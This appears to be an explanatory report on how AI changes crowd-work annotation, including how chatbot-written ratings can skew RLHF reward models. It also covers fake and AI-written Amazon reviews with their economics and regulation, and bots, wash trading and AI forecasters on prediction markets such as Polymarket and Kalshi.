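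Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an "assessment" of its services, so it is unclear whether chatbots were a cause. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said the platform had been declining for years as Amazon invested less and rivals drew workers away. Some insurance and travel companies were still using it and had 35 days to find a replacement. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers, but the company has not disclosed how many were still active. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who once relied on the site for a full-time income, describes the work as typically underpaid.

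The closure also makes much of the evidence on contamination out of date. Mechanical Turk had the highest rates in several comparisons between platforms, and buyers can no longer choose it. Some of the people and accounts behind those rates are presumably still active and may move to other open platforms.

Demand for annotation has moved towards firms that supply selected workers, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. This shift has hurt generalists. In October 2025 Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors. The next month Business Insider reported that a Mercor project paid $16 an hour, though some of the firm's contractors had earned as much as $60 on earlier projects. One worker said Mercor had shut down a project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed in September 2025 that its average pay was $95 an hour, against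 about $30 at rivals. That average is compatible with $16 projects if other contractors earn far more.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for some professionals, though the work is precarious. But expertise does not guarantee high pay. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public advertisements, shows typical rates for US-based work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranging from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. A high advertised rate does not guarantee many hours of work either. The casilli.fr essay describes an investigation that found thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" whom firms had recruited and then left idle.

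All this fits the idea that buyers now use models for general work and pay people for what models can't yet do. But pay for generalists would also fall if many more people applied for the same jobs, and we can't separate the two causes using the reported cuts.

Higher rates also make impersonation more profitable. At $95 an hour, an impostor who bought an account for $100 would recover the money after little more than an hour of accepted work. The annotation buyer's main protections are then credential checks and reviewers who know the subject well enough to recognise a bad critique.

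### Why contaminated preferences do the most damage

If a worker asks a chatbot whether a photograph shows a cyclist and the chatbot is right, the buyer has overpaid but still has a correct label. When the buyer is paying for a preference, however, the answer's value depends entirely on whose preference it is.

Developers commonly use preferences in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators choose between two replies to the same request. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which reply people would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the recorded choices are wrong in a consistent direction, the chatbot learns preferences that its users don't share.

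Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, and a chatbot always chooses B, perhaps because B is longer. If a share *f* of the ratings come from that chatbot, the recorded share for A is

0.6(1 − f)

which drops below one half once *f* exceeds 16.7%. The reward model would then learn that people prefer B. Random clicking cannot do this. If the same share *f* of raters chose at random, A's share would be 0.6 − 0.1*f*, which never falls below one half. Saboteurs who pick whichever reply they themselves like less are also a smaller threat than the chatbot. With a share *f* of them, A's share would be 0.6 − 0.2*f*, so they would have to make up more than half the workforce to reverse the result.

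The closer people's opinions are to an even split, the less contamination it takes:

| People who prefer A | Share of chatbot ratings that makes B look preferred |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

This is a worst case, since a real chatbot would sometimes choose A and workers would use different chatbots. Still, the thresholds for close questions are below the rates that Veselovsky's team estimated for uninstructed workers on Prolific. Those workers were doing a writing task, though, and choosing between two replies takes less effort, so there is less reason to cheat. But a click leaves no text for a reviewer to examine. Developers often ask for a written explanation too, which is useful as training data but is the part of the job that a chatbot does most easily. Checking whether several raters agree on each pair doesn't solve the problem either, because raters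 who use the same chatbot will agree.

Similar damage occurs when the ratings are for testing. If a developer hires people to compare its chatbot with a rival's, and some of them ask one of the two chatbots which reply is better, that chatbot is partly judging its own replies. Among the 100 experienced researchers in Velutharambath's survey, 58 had hired crowd workers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to produce training data. Developers may discover bad training data later, when people test the finished model and dislike the result, but they may miss the problem if the testers also relied on chatbots.

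## What do AI-written reviews do to shoppers and honest sellers?

Sellers pay for fake reviews that praise their own products, and the losses fall on shoppers and rival sellers. In a survey, by contrast, the client who pays for the answers is also the one harmed when they are fake. Most of the evidence on the losses from fake reviews predates chatbots. On a large shopping site, writing the text is only a small part of the cost of a fake review, so AI matters most on sites where anyone can post.

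### Why sellers buy fake reviews

In *Misinformation and Mistrust* (2024), Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li studied sellers who advertised in private Facebook groups for people willing to leave five-star reviews on Amazon. Research assistants monitored these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and recorded about 1,500 products, most priced under $50. Sellers refunded the purchase through PayPal once the five-star review appeared, and some added $5 to $10.

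Because the reviewer really buys the product, the seller gets most of the price back from Amazon. Amazon keeps a commission of about 15%, and the seller also covers sales tax of about 6.6% and PayPal's fee of 2.9%. Together these come to roughly a quarter of the price. If *c* is what the product costs the seller to supply, *p* its price and *r* any extra payment to the reviewer, a fake review costs

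c + 0.25p + r

For a $24 kettle that costs the seller $8, that is $14, or as much as $24 if the reviewer also gets $10.

A seller pays for a fake review once, but the review keeps raising the product's rating for as long as it stays up. Gandhi's team estimated that most sellers who bought reviews would recover the cost of a fake within a few quarters. Only about half of honest sellers would recover it within two years if they bought one, because they already had more and better reviews. Faking bad reviews of a rival pays much less, since the attacker has to buy the rival's product at full price and then shares any diverted customers with every other seller. The estimates leave out the risk that Amazon removes the product or closes the seller's account.

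Amazon data suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews tend to offer worse products than honest sellers, contrary to some economists' argument that fake reviews might help shoppers if mainly good sellers bought them as advertising. After excluding reviews by people who had given five stars to several suspicious products, researchers estimated that a manipulator's product had a 41% chance of giving a buyer a five-star experience, compared with 64% for an honest seller's. Fake reviews raised manipulators' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars.

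### Misled about one product, or suspicious of all of them

A fake review can mislead shoppers about the product it praises, which Gandhi's team calls misinformation. Shoppers who know that fakes exist may also discount every rating, including honest ones, an effect the team calls mistrust.

To measure mistrust, the researchers surveyed 401 people on Prolific in July 2023. Each participant looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated the percent chance that the seller had bought reviews. The researchers knew whether each seller had done so, and randomly varied the star rating and number of reviews on the page to see how these affected suspicion. A participant who answered *x*% earned *x* cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − *x* cents if not.

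This payment rule is flawed because it rewards extreme answers. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% earns 52 cents on average by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. The median answers, 40% for manipulators and 36% for honest sellers, suggest that many participants answered sincerely anyway.

Judging by those medians, people were also poor at telling the two groups apart. High ratings made shoppers more suspicious, but the number of reviews had little effect. In April 2024 the team let another 100 people also read the reviews. Their average answers were 35.2% for manipulators and 34.8% for honest sellers, so reading the text did not help.

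A worked example shows why general suspicion is a poor defence. Suppose kettle A pleases 60% of its buyers, but half its reviews are fake, so 80% of its reviews are positive. Kettle B pleases 75% of its buyers and all its reviews are genuine. A trusting shopper prefers A. A suspicious shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that either seller has bought reviews, and that a manipulator's reviews are 38% fake. These figures are close to the survey averages. If A's seller has cheated, the shopper reckons that the true share of happy buyers is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 68%. Allowing for the 60% chance that the rating is honest, the shopper's estimate is

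0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 80% = 75%

The same calculation for B gives 69%. The suspicious shopper expects less from both kettles and still picks the worse one.

The team's full model is similar but also accounts for the number of reviews and the usual quality of each kind of seller. In the model, shoppers choose by the quality they expect, not by the rating itself, so the researchers can change ratings and suspicion separately. They estimated how strongly shoppers respond to expected quality and price from 81,364 weekly observations of products, inferring many of the sales from changes in the stock levels Amazon displays. A 1% rise in expected quality raised sales by about 1.5%.

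That estimate assumes that changes in a product's rating are largely unrelated to other causes of its sales. If sellers also advertise more while they are buying reviews, some of the sales attributed to the reviews may have come from the advertising.

### What removing the fakes would change

Manipulators sold 25.4% more units, and honest sellers 4.1% fewer, than they would in a simulated market with no fake reviews and no suspicion of them. The median manipulator raised its price by 23 cents, while the median honest seller cut its price by 6 cents to compete. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports slightly larger sales effects from the 2025 version of the study, a 27.2% gain for manipulators and a 4.4% loss for honest sellers.

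The 2024 draft also contains simulations that separate the effects of fakes and suspicion. Here are the changes they imply, compared with the actual market, where both are present:

| Simulated change | Manipulators' unit sales | Honest sellers' unit sales | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes disappear and shoppers trust ratings again | −20% | +4.3% | +0.7% | +1.0% |
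| Fakes disappear but suspicion remains | −23% | +2.7% | +0.8% | −0.8% |
| Fakes remain but suspicion disappears | +1.7% | +1.7% | −0.1% | +1.7% |

Shoppers do best in the second row. Sellers who can't stand out through their ratings have to compete on price, and the lower prices slightly outweigh the mistakes that suspicious shoppers make. That row is the worst for Amazon, because quietly deleting fakes loses it the manipulators' sales without winning back shoppers' trust. Amazon would earn the most if the fakes stayed and shoppers believed them, though shoppers would presumably catch on.

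The draft is inconsistent about how fake reviews affect Amazon's revenue. The text reports a slight increase, but the detailed results show a decrease of about 1%. The revised *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Both versions find that Amazon has limited incentives to police them.

The average loss to shoppers is small, at 15 cents in one part of the draft and 24 cents in another, for products with a median price of about $24. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK, found a far larger loss of about 12 cents for each dollar spent. Participants chose among five products at the same price, one of them inferior. The loss on Amazon may be smaller partly because manipulators made only about 16% of the sales in the data, and because honest sellers could respond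 by cutting their prices.

### What AI changes

AI saves sellers little on fake Amazon reviews. In a Facebook deal, the reviewer writes the text in return for a free product, such as a kettle, and someone still has to buy the kettle even if a chatbot writes the review. AI might let sellers stop paying reviewers the extra $5 to $10, or make it easier to recruit people who dislike writing.

On a company's own website, or any site that accepts reviews without a purchase, writing the text is a much larger part of the cost of a fake review. If an employee earns $18 an hour and spends five minutes on each review, a thousand reviews cost $1,500 and take about two working weeks. A chatbot could write them in an afternoon for a few dollars. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in 2024 against Rytr, an AI writing service, it alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands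 of reviews. It also alleged that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed in. The subscribers may not have posted all of them.

AI could also make fake reviews more varied. Paid reviewers tend to sound alike because they are praising products they hardly know. In crowd-work experiments by Veselovsky's team, AI-written summaries were more alike than human ones, so an operator would have to ask the chatbot for different styles and stories, but that takes little effort.

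Better writing probably won't fool many more shoppers, since they already could not spot the fakes from 2019 and 2020. It is a bigger problem for software that looks for repetitive wording. Gandhi's team used a method that mainly looks for products with an unusual number of reviewers in common, and it classified 86% of products correctly. Varied text does not hide shared reviewers, so an operator would need many more accounts to evade this method. The cost of accounts therefore matters here, as it does on survey panels.

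### How many reviews are AI-written?

Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, used software from the detection company Pangram to check 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling products. It flagged 909, or 3%, as AI-generated with high confidence. Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits if people think the problem is serious. The 3% figure also depends on the detector's error rate, which Spero does not give. If it wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, about 290 of the 909 would be false alarms.

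Best-sellers may also be the wrong place to look for paid reviews. In the earlier Amazon data, the median product that bought reviews had 77 reviews, while close competitors typically had 274. A new product with few reviews gains more from each extra one.

Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others, and 10% gave one star, compared with 22%. We would expect this pattern if sellers had paid for some of the flagged reviews but not all of them. If every paid review gave five stars, and honest buyers who used a chatbot rated products like everyone else, then about 37% of the flagged reviews were paid, based on the five-star shares, or 55%, based on the one-star shares. That would make roughly 1.1% to 1.7% of all the reviews both AI-written and fake. Happy customers may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, in which case the true figure is lower.

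Honest buyers may use AI to turn a few dictated complaints about a kettle's leaking lid into a paragraph, or to help them write in a second language. Their reviews still report real experiences, much like survey answers whose grammar a chatbot has fixed. But if the chatbot makes up details, such as how well the kettle works after six months, readers cannot tell which parts came from the buyer.

Amazon's "verified purchase" badge shows that an account bought the product through Amazon, not that the reviewer used it, liked it or paid for it in the end. Spero found the badge on 93% of the flagged reviews and concluded that it is no longer reliable on its own. It was already unreliable before chatbots, because the reviewers in the Facebook groups earned it by buying the products. Spero gives no badge rate for the human reviews, so we can't tell from the 93% whether AI-written reviews are more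 or less likely to carry the badge.

### When AI summarises the reviews

Many shoppers now see a summary before any review. Amazon introduced AI summaries in August 2023. Its system finds the topics that reviews mention most often, classifies those reviews as positive or negative about each topic, and writes a short paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the common topics have no influence on the summary.

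Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* that such summaries favour fakes, because paid reviewers tend to write longer reviews full of general praise, while genuine buyers mention details specific to their own experience. In an archive of older reviews, fakes mentioned an average of 0.40 of the topics Amazon had extracted for the product, compared with 0.26 for genuine five-star reviews.

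They also collected 16,851 products from Amazon search results in September 2025. They suspected a product of manipulation if RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of product reviews, graded it C or worse. About one product in nine met this test. Even after allowing for star ratings, the suspect products had more favourable summaries than other products on the same page of results, by about 0.11 on a five-star scale.

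After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of suspect products improved by about 20% relative to other products. The sales ranks of products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys fake reviews, worsened by about 10% relative to those of products from other sellers.

The first of these findings is the most convincing. The sales finding is weaker because RateBud's grades date from two years after the summaries began and depend partly on how quickly a product collected its reviews. A product whose sales rose sharply for some other reason would collect reviews quickly and might get a worse grade as a result. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

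The fake reviews in the archive come from earlier research on human reviewers, so the effect doesn't depend on AI-written reviews. Chatbots could strengthen the effect if sellers use them to produce many similar reviews that stick to the common topics. If sellers ask for varied, quirky reviews instead, those reviews might influence the summaries less.

### Will shoppers give up on reviews?

There are reasons to doubt that trust in reviews will suddenly collapse, though Spero warned that it will soon be hard to trust any review on the internet unless platforms act. Shoppers in the 2023 survey already thought, on average, that 31% of Amazon's products had bought fake reviews, compared with 19% in the researchers' data. People still shopped there, and in the simulations fakes and suspicion together reduced total unit sales by only 0.3%. When participants in the 2024 survey could read reviews,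 they did so 86% of the time.

Fakes also can't drive most honest reviewers away by lowering their pay, as can happen in survey panels, because those reviewers are unpaid. Honest reviewers might still stop writing if they thought nobody believed them. A model built on data from 2019 and 2020 can't show what would happen if most reviews were fake.

A gradual loss for good sellers seems more likely. In the 2023 survey, average suspicion rose from about 35% for the lowest-rated products to 46% for the highest-rated. An honest seller with excellent ratings therefore benefits less from them, and shoppers' suspicion doesn't help identify sellers who bought their ratings.

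### What the law forbids

The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule took effect in October 2024. According to Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*, it forbids businesses to create, buy or spread reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience or come from people who did not use the product. Businesses also may not offer rewards for positive reviews only. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule*, the rule also bans undisclosed reviews by insiders and the suppression of negative reviews. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

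These bans apply to reviews of experiences that aren't real, regardless of who wrote them. Spero's claim that AI-generated reviews are illegal under federal law is therefore too broad, because it would include the review by the honest buyer who dictated complaints about the lid.

Enforcement of the FTC's consumer reviews rule started slowly. DLA Piper (2025) counted a single case by December 2025, against Growth Cave, which allegedly used testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for it. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reported that the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December.

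In 2025, the FTC cancelled an order that had banned Rytr from offering AI tools for writing reviews (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*). The commissioners reasoned in the *Rytr Order* that the facts in the original complaint did not show Rytr had broken the law. Sellers who post fake reviews remain liable, but the agency no longer treats supplying a tool that could write them as a violation in itself.

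Larger cases followed in 2026:

- In April the FTC charged TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller. The agency alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that bots ran fake profiles that posted software-generated comments on its social media pages. The FTC later finalised a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its owners will pay $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest.
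- In May the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed repair business with no technicians, for writing and buying fake reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.
- In November the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations about delivery times, cotton and the authenticity of its reviews, as reported by D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. The company did not admit liability.

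None of these cases was mainly about AI-written product reviews. The maximum penalty is large enough that a seller who hopes to make $50 from a fake review would lose money on average if the chance of paying it exceeded about one in 1,060. But the FTC has brought only a handful of cases in two years, while Gandhi's team found 1,500 products seeking fake reviews in nine months, so most sellers probably face a much lower risk.

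UK law puts more responsibility on review sites than the US rule, which does not hold a site responsible merely for hosting fake reviews that others post. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned posting or commissioning fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover without going to court. In 2025, Google and Amazon both promised the authority to do more against fake reviews. The UK duty gives a platform a reason to remove fakes even when, as in the Amazon simulations, removing them quietly would cost it money.

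## Do bots ruin prediction markets or improve them?

A correct bet improves a prediction market's price whether a person or a bot places it, whereas a fake review misleads shoppers because they wanted a real buyer's experience. Running a bot isn't in itself fraud, since its owner risks money on the answer and hasn't promised anyone that a person chose it. Bots can still do damage, for example by driving out well-informed traders or by making it look as if many people are trading.

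### How bets set the price

A winning contract pays $1, so a trader's average gain from buying one is their estimate of the chance minus the price. At 62 cents, someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 8 cents a contract. They keep buying while the price is below 70 cents, which pushes it up. Someone who puts the chance at 50% sells, which pushes it down. The price depends on how much money each side will risk, so it is neither a vote among traders nor an average of their beliefs.

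*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tests whether an unrepresentative crowd produces a biased price, using data supplied by Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, on the last month of the 2024 US presidential race. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Their money came from areas where only 28% of voters chose Republicans, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns. Traders with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the money, and their bets were unrelated to the politics of their home areas. A small group of active traders seems to have set the price while many others backed the candidate they liked.

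Kalshi also beat the polling models on the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened (lower is better). In the national race, the markets with no cap on bets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whoever wins, and a constant 58% for Donald Trump scores about 0.18. The markets therefore scored better because they rated Trump's chances several points higher in a race he won, and we can't tell from one election whether that was good judgment or luck. The polling model FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241, in 24 House races that drew less than $250,000 in total.

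Evidence from many events is stronger. On Polymarket, the largest prediction market, events priced at 30 cents happened about 30% of the time and events priced at 80 cents about 80% of the time, according to Edelstein (2026), in *Study*. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that political prices on Polymarket and Kalshi tend to be too close to 50%, so a political favourite wins more often than its price suggests.

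### Who makes the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so outsiders can work out what each account, or *wallet*, has gained or lost. An April 2026 Bloomberg article reported results from two separate analyses of these records, and the two are easy to mix up.

Most users lose money, according to Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto, HEC Montréal and ESSEC Business School. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* examined 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* cites their finding that 68.8% of 2.4 million users have lost money since 2022. An earlier draft of the paper, with a smaller sample, put the share at 70.8%.

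Bloomberg journalists Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, looked at about two million wallets active since the start of 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*, 5% of the wallets, which were bot-like, accounted for 75% of the trading. These wallets made $131 million between them, mostly through 823 accounts that each gained more than $100,000. The other wallets lost the same amount, an average of about $69 each. Almost half of all wallets won or lost less than $10, while more than 100,000 lost at least $1,000.

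The journalists counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded, or made 1,000 trades in all. The definition comes from Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego. It is based only on the number of trades, so a simple script or a person trading fifty times a day would qualify. None of these wallets need have used a language model. Most of the bots lost money too.

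Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades. Bots picked the right side 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million, while ordinary traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. The difference comes from the prices they paid. A contract bought at 50 cents gains 50 cents if it wins, but one bought at 85 cents gains only 15, so the buyer has to be right 85% of the time to break even. Bots typically bought more than eight days before the outcome, while ordinary traders bought about three days before, when the price already reflected much of the news.

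Akey's team reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the winners are better at picking contracts. Contracts bought by the top 2% of traders turned out to be worth 8 to 15 cents more than the traders had paid. But a trader can do well on this measure either by getting a good price or by forecasting well, so both findings can be true. Both also suggest that winners benefit from *limit orders*, which are offers to trade at a stated price that wait for someone to accept them. Edelstein reports that a trader who only posts such offers is almost 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepts other people's.

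Some bots make money without forecasting anything. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49, buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a paper from the Spanish research institute IMDEA, estimates that traders made about $40 million from such *arbitrage* on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. DL News reported that the three most successful wallets made $4.2 million from some 10,200 bets, or roughly $400 a bet. Arbitrage helps readers by making prices consistent with one another, but it adds no information about whether the event will happen.

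### A person against a faster bot

Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes a bot that traded 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts by reacting to price moves on large exchanges before Polymarket's prices caught up. A simplified example shows how this affects a person trading against the bot.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if bitcoin is higher at 3:15 than it was at 3:00. At 3:05 the chance of that is 50%. A person offers to buy 100 contracts at 49 cents and to sell 100 at 51, hoping to earn a cent on each from traders who don't want to wait. At 3:06 bitcoin jumps and the chance rises to 71%. Before the person can cancel the offers, a bot buys all 100 contracts for $51. They are now worth $71 on average, so the bot gains $20 and the person loses $20.

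The person's estimate was right when they made the offer, but a minute later the offer was mispriced. They would need 20 ordinary customers, each trading 100 contracts, to recover the loss. In general, the margin they must charge on each side to break even is the share of orders that come from fast bots multiplied by the size of the jump. If one order in ten comes from a fast bot, the margin has to be 2.1 cents instead of one cent. A bot that cancels its own offers in time can charge less, so customers trade with it and the person stops posting prices.

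Customers gain from this as long as bots compete with one another. The public gains very little, because the bots only move the contract's price to 71 cents a few seconds earlier, using information already visible on the exchange. The easy profits may also be gone. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites a test of a model that used 43 signals, including trading on the exchange Binance, to bet on Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contracts. The model did no better than Polymarket's own prices and lost a little money in simulated trading.

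### What does the price lose when amateurs leave?

Some of the amateurs who give up have knowledge nobody else has. Suppose traders are betting on whether a factory will open by June, and a builder on the site knows that the work is late. A bot's speed doesn't help here, because there is nothing online for it to react to. The builder only needs to accept a price, not post one, and bots can make that more attractive by narrowing margins, which lets people use slightly better information. For example, someone who puts the chance at 62% has no reason to buy at 65 cents but can expect to gain a cent on average at 61. The people whom bots drive out are mostly slow price-posters and late buyers, who add less.

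Data on who moves prices partly support this. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors analysed 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, according to the Jerusalem Post. They found that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. They also flagged 1,950 suspected insiders, whose accounts opened shortly before one event and became inactive after it. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did, but traded on too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy. Private knowledge therefore seems to matter a great deal on a few questions and hardly at all on most.

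The trouble is that informed traders profit from the losses of noise traders. The same study found that the 67% of accounts it classed as unlucky or unskilled bore all the losses on the platform. As Crane and Strumpf explain, economists have shown that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never trade with each other, because an offer to bet would suggest that the other trader knew something. Informed traders need people who bet for fun, out of loyalty or by mistake.

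If amateurs leave, the price of a popular contract may hardly change at first, but small, useful markets would lose the few experts they have. A forecast from one commercial AI system cost $8 in July 2026, so a new one every day for a month costs $240. In a market with $8,000 of trading, the forecaster's owner would have to win roughly 3% of all the money traded just to cover this. Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccination averaged $8,000 when the exchange opened in 2021, according to Asterisk (2026). A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, and they did.

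### Does more trading bring more accuracy?

If losing bets pay for research, markets should get more accurate as they grow. A writer in Asterisk, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, tested this on Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026. Among markets that ran for 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no significant link. The writer judged 6,797 of about 194,000 markets potentially useful to anyone except gamblers. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving, while their median trading volume fell. Roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi goes on sports, and little of the growth there seems to reach other subjects.

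The amount of trading is also a poor measure of how many people are taking part, because some of it is fake. *Wash trading* is buying and selling without taking a position, to make a market look busy. Suppose an operator with two wallets sells 100 contracts from one to the other at 60 cents each, then back again, for ten trades in all. The market records $600 of trading, but the operator owns what they started with.

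Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for clusters of wallets that trade almost only with each other. They estimated that such trading began to rise on Polymarket in July 2024 and reached nearly 60% of the total that December. It averaged 25% over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). The figures are uncertain because honest bots that trade constantly on both sides can look similar. A likely motive, which Silverman and colleagues mention, is to earn cryptocurrency rewards that customers expect to depend on activity.

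An operator who poses as a crowd in this way distorts prices less than a fake answer distorts a survey, because a wash trade at the going price doesn't move the price. "Wash trading doesn't add liquidity or information to the market," one of the researchers, Yash Kanoria of Columbia University, told Fortune (2025). Wash trading misleads readers who treat heavy trading as a sign that a price is reliable. It may also make Asterisk's results less clear, because a market full of wash trades counts as busy.

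### AI forecasters against people

Most of the bots described so far react to prices. An *AI forecaster* is a language model that researches a question and gives a probability, and the best ones have caught up with the best people in about a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from 2025, the leading model had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. Language models had already passed the median member of the public. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

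The human forecasts in that comparison date from July 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the bots are being compared with two-year-old human work. The objection is fair, and the best test is a contest in which both sides forecast the same questions at the same time. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus also holds an open seasonal cup, and in July 2026 its forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer one. By September an AI had won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

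AI forecasters also trade. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder told the blogger Scott Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder said the AI could not do this again because it had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. The AI earned money from wrong prices and its bets corrected them, which is how a prediction market should work.

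But AI forecasters also learn from the markets. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries would have done better by repeating that price, and none clearly beat it. The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would score 50, and copying the price would score 70.9. These models are basic, and the leading systems do their own research. Still, if people consulted an AI instead of betting, many AI forecasters would lose their best source.

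### Contests without stakes

Many forecasting sites, including Metaculus, ask people for probabilities but don't have them bet money. The sites combine the answers, often with a kind of average. This works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If each of 100 people is typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by 10/√100, or one point.

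Now suppose 50 of the 100 paste in the same forecast from the same chatbot, which is also typically off by 10 points. Its error makes up half the average and nothing cancels it. The typical error of the average is then

10 × √(0.5² + 0.5²/50)

or about five points. With a much better chatbot, typically off by four points, it is still about two. Real crowds never get down to one point, because people read the same news and share some errors, so copying does less damage than this in practice. If the chatbot is better than the whole crowd, copying even helps, though it would be simpler to ask the chatbot once.

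Stakes limit the effect of many people using the same AI system. If a contract costs 62 cents and the system estimates a 70% chance, the first person to use it can buy until the price reaches 70 cents. The next nine people with the same system then have no reason to buy, whereas in a contest without stakes, all ten forecasts would count. The price can still reflect the AI's mistake, but anyone who knows better and is willing to bet can earn money by correcting it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) warns that a bias can persist in the price when few informed traders bet against it.

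The field evidence for this kind of damage is thin. Wilson found that a team of all 274 Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, much further than the ten best bots did, but either weak bots or shared errors could explain that. Dominus found one leading ForecastBench entry whose forecasts were within half a point of the market price 67% of the time, but a forecaster can agree with the market without copying it. Metaculus marks its known bots on the leaderboard, as a screenshot in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows, so the site can separate them from people when calculating a human average. A participant who quietly pastes in a chatbot's answer gets no such label, and has less reason not to do it when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. A site that pays for forecasts would also need a payment rule that doesn't reward copies.

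### What regulators are doing

US regulators have focused on who is trading and whether traders can influence the outcome, and have not tried to ban bots. A rule that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission completed in November 2026 requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to tell when two accounts that keep trading with each other have the same owner. The commission has less power over Polymarket's cryptocurrency platform, which is offshore. The commission's chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that it was pursuing Americans who reach the platform through virtual private networks and using AI to find suspicious trading patterns, according to Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026).

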